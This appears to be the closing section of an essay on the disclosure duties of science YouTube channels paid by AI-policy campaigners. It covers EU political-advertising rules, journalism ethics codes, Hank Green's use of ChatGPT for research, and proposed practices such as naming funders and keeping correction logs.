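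A science channel can claim an exemption under the regulation because it has editorial responsibility for its videos or because the presenter sincerely holds the view, but not if someone paid specifically for the message. The European Commission published the final text of its *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* on 8 October 2025. The Slovenian version, the Slovenian government's *Smernice k izvajanju Uredbe EU 2024 900*, exempts influencers who discuss political reforms if nobody paid them to. A paid presenter therefore can't rely on sincerity, so Derek Muller's reply to his critics, that nobody has to pay him to hold his view of driverless cars, wouldn't exempt him.

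Payment can be in kind. In one of the draft's examples, an industry group pays for creators to attend a Brussels event about a pending law and asks for a social media post in return. The draft counts this as remuneration. The July 2026 programme in Berkeley, which housed creators on condition that they post daily, is harder to classify. The organisers didn't require videos about AI, so the free rent was not obviously payment for any particular message. General grants raise the same difficulty, because a funder could support a channel for years without triggering the rule, even though paying for a single video would trigger it.

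If the first version in the table counts as political advertising, the nonprofit must tell the channel that it does. The channel, as the publisher, must label the video as a political advertisement and name the sponsor, anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and the law concerned. It must also provide a notice stating how much was paid, whether the money is public or private, and whether it came from outside the Union. If the channel can't get this information, it must not publish the video. YouTube doesn't share these duties unless someone pays it to carry the message, for instance by boosting the video.

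Viewers would learn far more from this than from "Includes paid promotion", but the regulation doesn't cover accuracy, so a properly labelled video can still misreport a survey. The label requirement also doesn't apply if the nonprofit makes the video itself and posts it on its own channel without paying to promote it. That seems reasonable, because viewers there already know who is speaking.

EU viewers may never see the label, because Google, which owns YouTube, announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU. YouTube would no longer allow paid political promotions covered by the regulation there, so a channel that followed the law could still break YouTube's rules. Liberties, a European civil-rights group, later called the platforms' self-regulation superficial and inadequate in *Undue Influence(rs)* (2025). After monitoring political advertising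 in Hungary, Liberties found that badly enforced bans don't reduce the risk, and suggested that campaigning was moving to less transparent routes, which would include unlabelled payments to trusted presenters.

The civil-society group Liberties asked how the rules would treat organisations that protest against domestic violence and demand tougher penalties. AI safety groups could reasonably ask the same about their own campaigns. But the labelling duty applies only when someone pays a creator, so volunteers who post their own views would not have to label them.

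### Journalists' codes and channels' own policies

The ethics code of the Society of Professional Journalists, a US group, is stricter than any of these laws. Under the code, journalists should separate news from advertising, "shun hybrids that blur the lines between the two" and label sponsored content prominently. They should also deny donors favoured treatment and correct mistakes promptly and visibly.

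The licensing video is such a hybrid, because the sponsor's cause is also the subject of the lesson. Labeling the video would satisfy one part of the code but not the advice to avoid hybrids. A reporter who wanted to follow the code fully would turn down the money or make the video without the nonprofit's involvement. The society can't punish a member who does neither, and a YouTube presenter may never have joined it.

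Some science channels have their own policies. Kurzgesagt publishes source lists and sends scripts to experts. In 2019 it deleted two older videos, about addiction and refugees, that it thought no longer met its standards, and made a video to explain why. That was unusually candid, but deleting a video means that someone who remembers an old claim can no longer check what the channel said.

A researcher writing for UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, thinks many YouTubers follow ethical standards that are "usually not in writing". If so, viewers can't hold channels to those standards, because they have never seen them. The researcher was thinking partly of a dispute that began that summer over how Hank Green prepares his videos.

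### Hank Green's use of ChatGPT

On 30 July 2026 Complexly, the educational company that Green runs with his brother John, posted an episode of *Ask Hank Anything* in which Green told his guest, "I appreciate the pushback." Viewers thought this sounded like a chatbot. They also noticed on-screen cards that corrected or questioned claims about cat saliva, mantis shrimp vision and artificial sweeteners, as Eastern Eye's *Hank Green to scale back YouTube content* reports.

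Green replied on X that he had ad-libbed the line, but acknowledged using ChatGPT to research the script "under a ton of pressure". He later deleted the post. In a longer apology on Reddit he said he was "mortified", according to Free Press Journal's *YouTuber Hank Green Apologises After Admitting His ChatGPT Use*. He said the chatbot had found research for him but hadn't written in his voice. He paused several projects and promised to work more slowly.

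Viewers were apparently partly right, but they relied on bad evidence. If Green's account is right, AI was used heavily in research, but he wrote the suspicious line himself. Daphne Ippolito, a language-technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that people who rely on AI for writing help start to sound like it. Style is therefore a poor test of whether a chatbot wrote a script. A presenter may sound like a chatbot without reading out its words, and a careful editor can remove every trace of a chatbot from a script that the chatbot largely wrote.

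The correction cards deserve more credit than they got. They show that someone at Complexly checked the claims and told viewers about the problems, but also that the checking came too late to keep doubtful claims out of the recording.

Green doesn't seem to have broken a YouTube rule. Creators must disclose realistic scenes that they made or altered with AI, but YouTube has said they don't have to disclose using AI for scripts or ideas. Sponsorship rules don't apply either, because nobody paid Green to use ChatGPT. If he had a duty to tell viewers how he made the video, it was separate from these rules.

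The duty to disclose the use of a chatbot for research can be weaker or stronger than the duty to name a sponsor, depending on how the presenter used it. If a presenter asks a chatbot for five papers and reads all five, viewers lose little by not knowing, just as they would if the presenter had used a library catalogue. A presenter who reads only the chatbot's summaries also relies on it to judge what the papers found, and may repeat an error without any way of noticing it. Green wrote that his process wasn't clear even to him, so he may not have been able to say whether he had read the papers or only the summaries.

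Presenters have a further reason to disclose their use of AI when a video is about AI risk. If a presenter uses ChatGPT to research the dangers of AI, an OpenAI product influences which evidence about OpenAI the presenter sees. There is no evidence that this biased any of Green's videos, and the disputed episode wasn't about AI risk. But viewers would want to know, as they would if OpenAI's press office had supplied the reading list.

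Science communicators disagree about when to use AI in their work. Kanta Dihal of Imperial College London sees value in software that filters more research than anyone could read. The molecular biologist Raven Baxter prefers to ask other scientists about subjects outside her field. Joe Hanson, who presents *Be Smart* on the American public broadcaster PBS, has used AI for complex topics and doubts that one rule can suit everyone. He thinks creators should be honest with their audiences and let the reaction guide them. That works only if creators disclose their methods first, and Green's audience couldn't react to his until an awkward phrase revealed them.

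The dispute has made others examine their own use of AI. Cobb (2026) reported in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that many creators and their business partners were reconsidering how they used it. In WNYC's *Your Personal AI Policy*, Vox reporter Marina Bolotnikova advised people to have their own AI policy. It would be even better for a channel that teaches to publish its policy.

### Whether educators owe more than campaigners

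A campaigner shouldn't lie or hide who is speaking, but may present one side. Does a channel that calls itself educational owe its viewers more, such as the evidence against its conclusion?

One reason to think so is that campaigners use educational channels because viewers trust them. Hanson calls trust "our currency" and thinks it matters even more in science communication than elsewhere. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Why working with content creators is becoming essential for ECIs* advises people who petition for EU legislation to work with trusted creators, who can reach new audiences and explain complicated subjects. A channel that has explained volcanoes and vaccines for years, with no stake in either, has given its viewers no reason to be on guard when it turns to a bill its sponsor supports. The best objection is that campaigners have always borrowed trust, and nobody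 demands that a doctor in a charity's advertisement present the other side. But viewers can see that the charity's film is an advertisement.

Young viewers are another reason for this duty, because children are less likely to recognise a sponsor's interest. The reply that other channels share the duty is largely right here, since it depends on who is watching. It applies to a gaming channel popular with 12-year-olds as well as to educational channels with young audiences.

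The case is stronger when videos are used in classrooms, where pupils can't click away. Green said in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *A conversation with Hank Green* that Crash Course, another of his shows, is "in a lot of American schools". A teacher who shows the licensing video needs to know that a campaign group paid for it, even if schools, not YouTubers, are responsible for lessons and the teacher is there to add context. In England and Wales, for example, state schools must not promote partisan political views and must take reasonable steps to present political issues in a balanced way. A teacher can't meet that duty without knowing who funded the video, and a disclosure that is only in the description may never appear on the classroom screen.

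Others object that teachers are allowed to have views. A biology teacher doesn't have to be neutral about evolution, and a philosophy lecturer can argue that extinction from AI is likely. This is a good argument against requiring neutrality, but a weaker defense of sponsored videos, because a lecturer's salary doesn't normally depend on reaching a particular conclusion, and students can ask questions or take another course. Presenters can meet most of the objection by labeling their opinions as such and telling viewers what an informed opponent would say.

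A duty to disclose and to report evidence fairly doesn't require a channel to stay silent about AI risk. The presenter can still call AI the most important problem in the world. This matters because the most serious objection to such a duty is that silence can mislead viewers too. If Evan Hubinger is right that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, a science channel that avoids the subject to seem impartial leaves its viewers badly informed. A rule requiring equal time for each side would be worse, since a cautious editor might drop the subject to avoid complaints, and equal time could create false balance.

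Strict rules could also favour wealthy outlets. Suppose checking a script properly takes 20 hours at $40 an hour, or $800. That is 2% of the budget for a $40,000 animation but 80% for a $1,000 video by one person. If every channel had to pay for expert review, some independent creators would stop covering difficult subjects, and those who continued might depend more on sponsors. It is best to start with duties that cost almost nothing. Naming a funder takes one sentence, and a small channel can post its sources even if it can't hire a reviewer. The EU took a similar approach when it eased record-keeping for very small firms that carry political advertising only as a marginal activity.

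A channel takes on an extra duty when it invites people to rely on the presenter's checking, whether or not it calls itself educational. A campaigner invites people to join a side, so viewers know they should look elsewhere for the other one. An educator who takes a campaigner's money should therefore say so, and should still include facts that hurt the campaign's case. This is a greater duty than a campaigner has, but an educator can meet it and still have a strong opinion.

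Creators who want journalists' legal privileges have a further reason to accept it. The UTS researcher told a meeting that YouTubers should have the same protections as journalists, and most of the audience agreed. European law already ties some privileges to standards. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) explain that media providers can claim safeguards when a large platform moderates their work, but only if they declare that they are editorially independent and that they answer to a regulator or a recognised code. A science channel that wanted this protection would need to put its unwritten standards on paper.

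### Practices for channels

Most of the practices below would work for a channel of any size.

| Practice | Problem it solves |
|---|---|
| Name the funder and its aim aloud, before the first claim | "Includes paid promotion" names nobody, and a description may not reach a classroom |
| State who could change or approve the script | Viewers can't tell a funder that only paid from one that helped write |
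| Separate the appeal to act from the lesson | Viewers may mistake a policy for a scientific finding |
| Link each main claim to a source and passage | A long source list can hide claims that nothing on it supports |
| Ask at least one reviewer who doubts the conclusion | Reviewers who agree with a script tend to miss the same errors |
| Say whether AI found, summarised or wrote anything, and who checked it | Viewers otherwise have to guess from a presenter's style |
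| Keep a dated correction log | Creators can't replace a published YouTube video at the same address, so old errors keep circulating |

In the invented case, the presenter could say at the start: "The Licence AI Foundation paid us $20,000 to make this video, and it's campaigning for the bill I mention at the end. It read the script and suggested changes, but we had the final say." This takes about 15 seconds, less than 2% of the video. The claim about having the final say must be true, so the channel needs a contract that lets it reject the foundation's changes and still get paid.

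A correction log should record what the channel said, what was wrong and when it found out. An entry might read: "3 March 2027. At 4:10 we said that most AI researchers expect human-level AI within a few years. The survey we cited gave a 50% chance by 2060." A viewer who saw the video in 2026 could then learn that the claim was wrong, and a critic could see how long the channel took to admit it.
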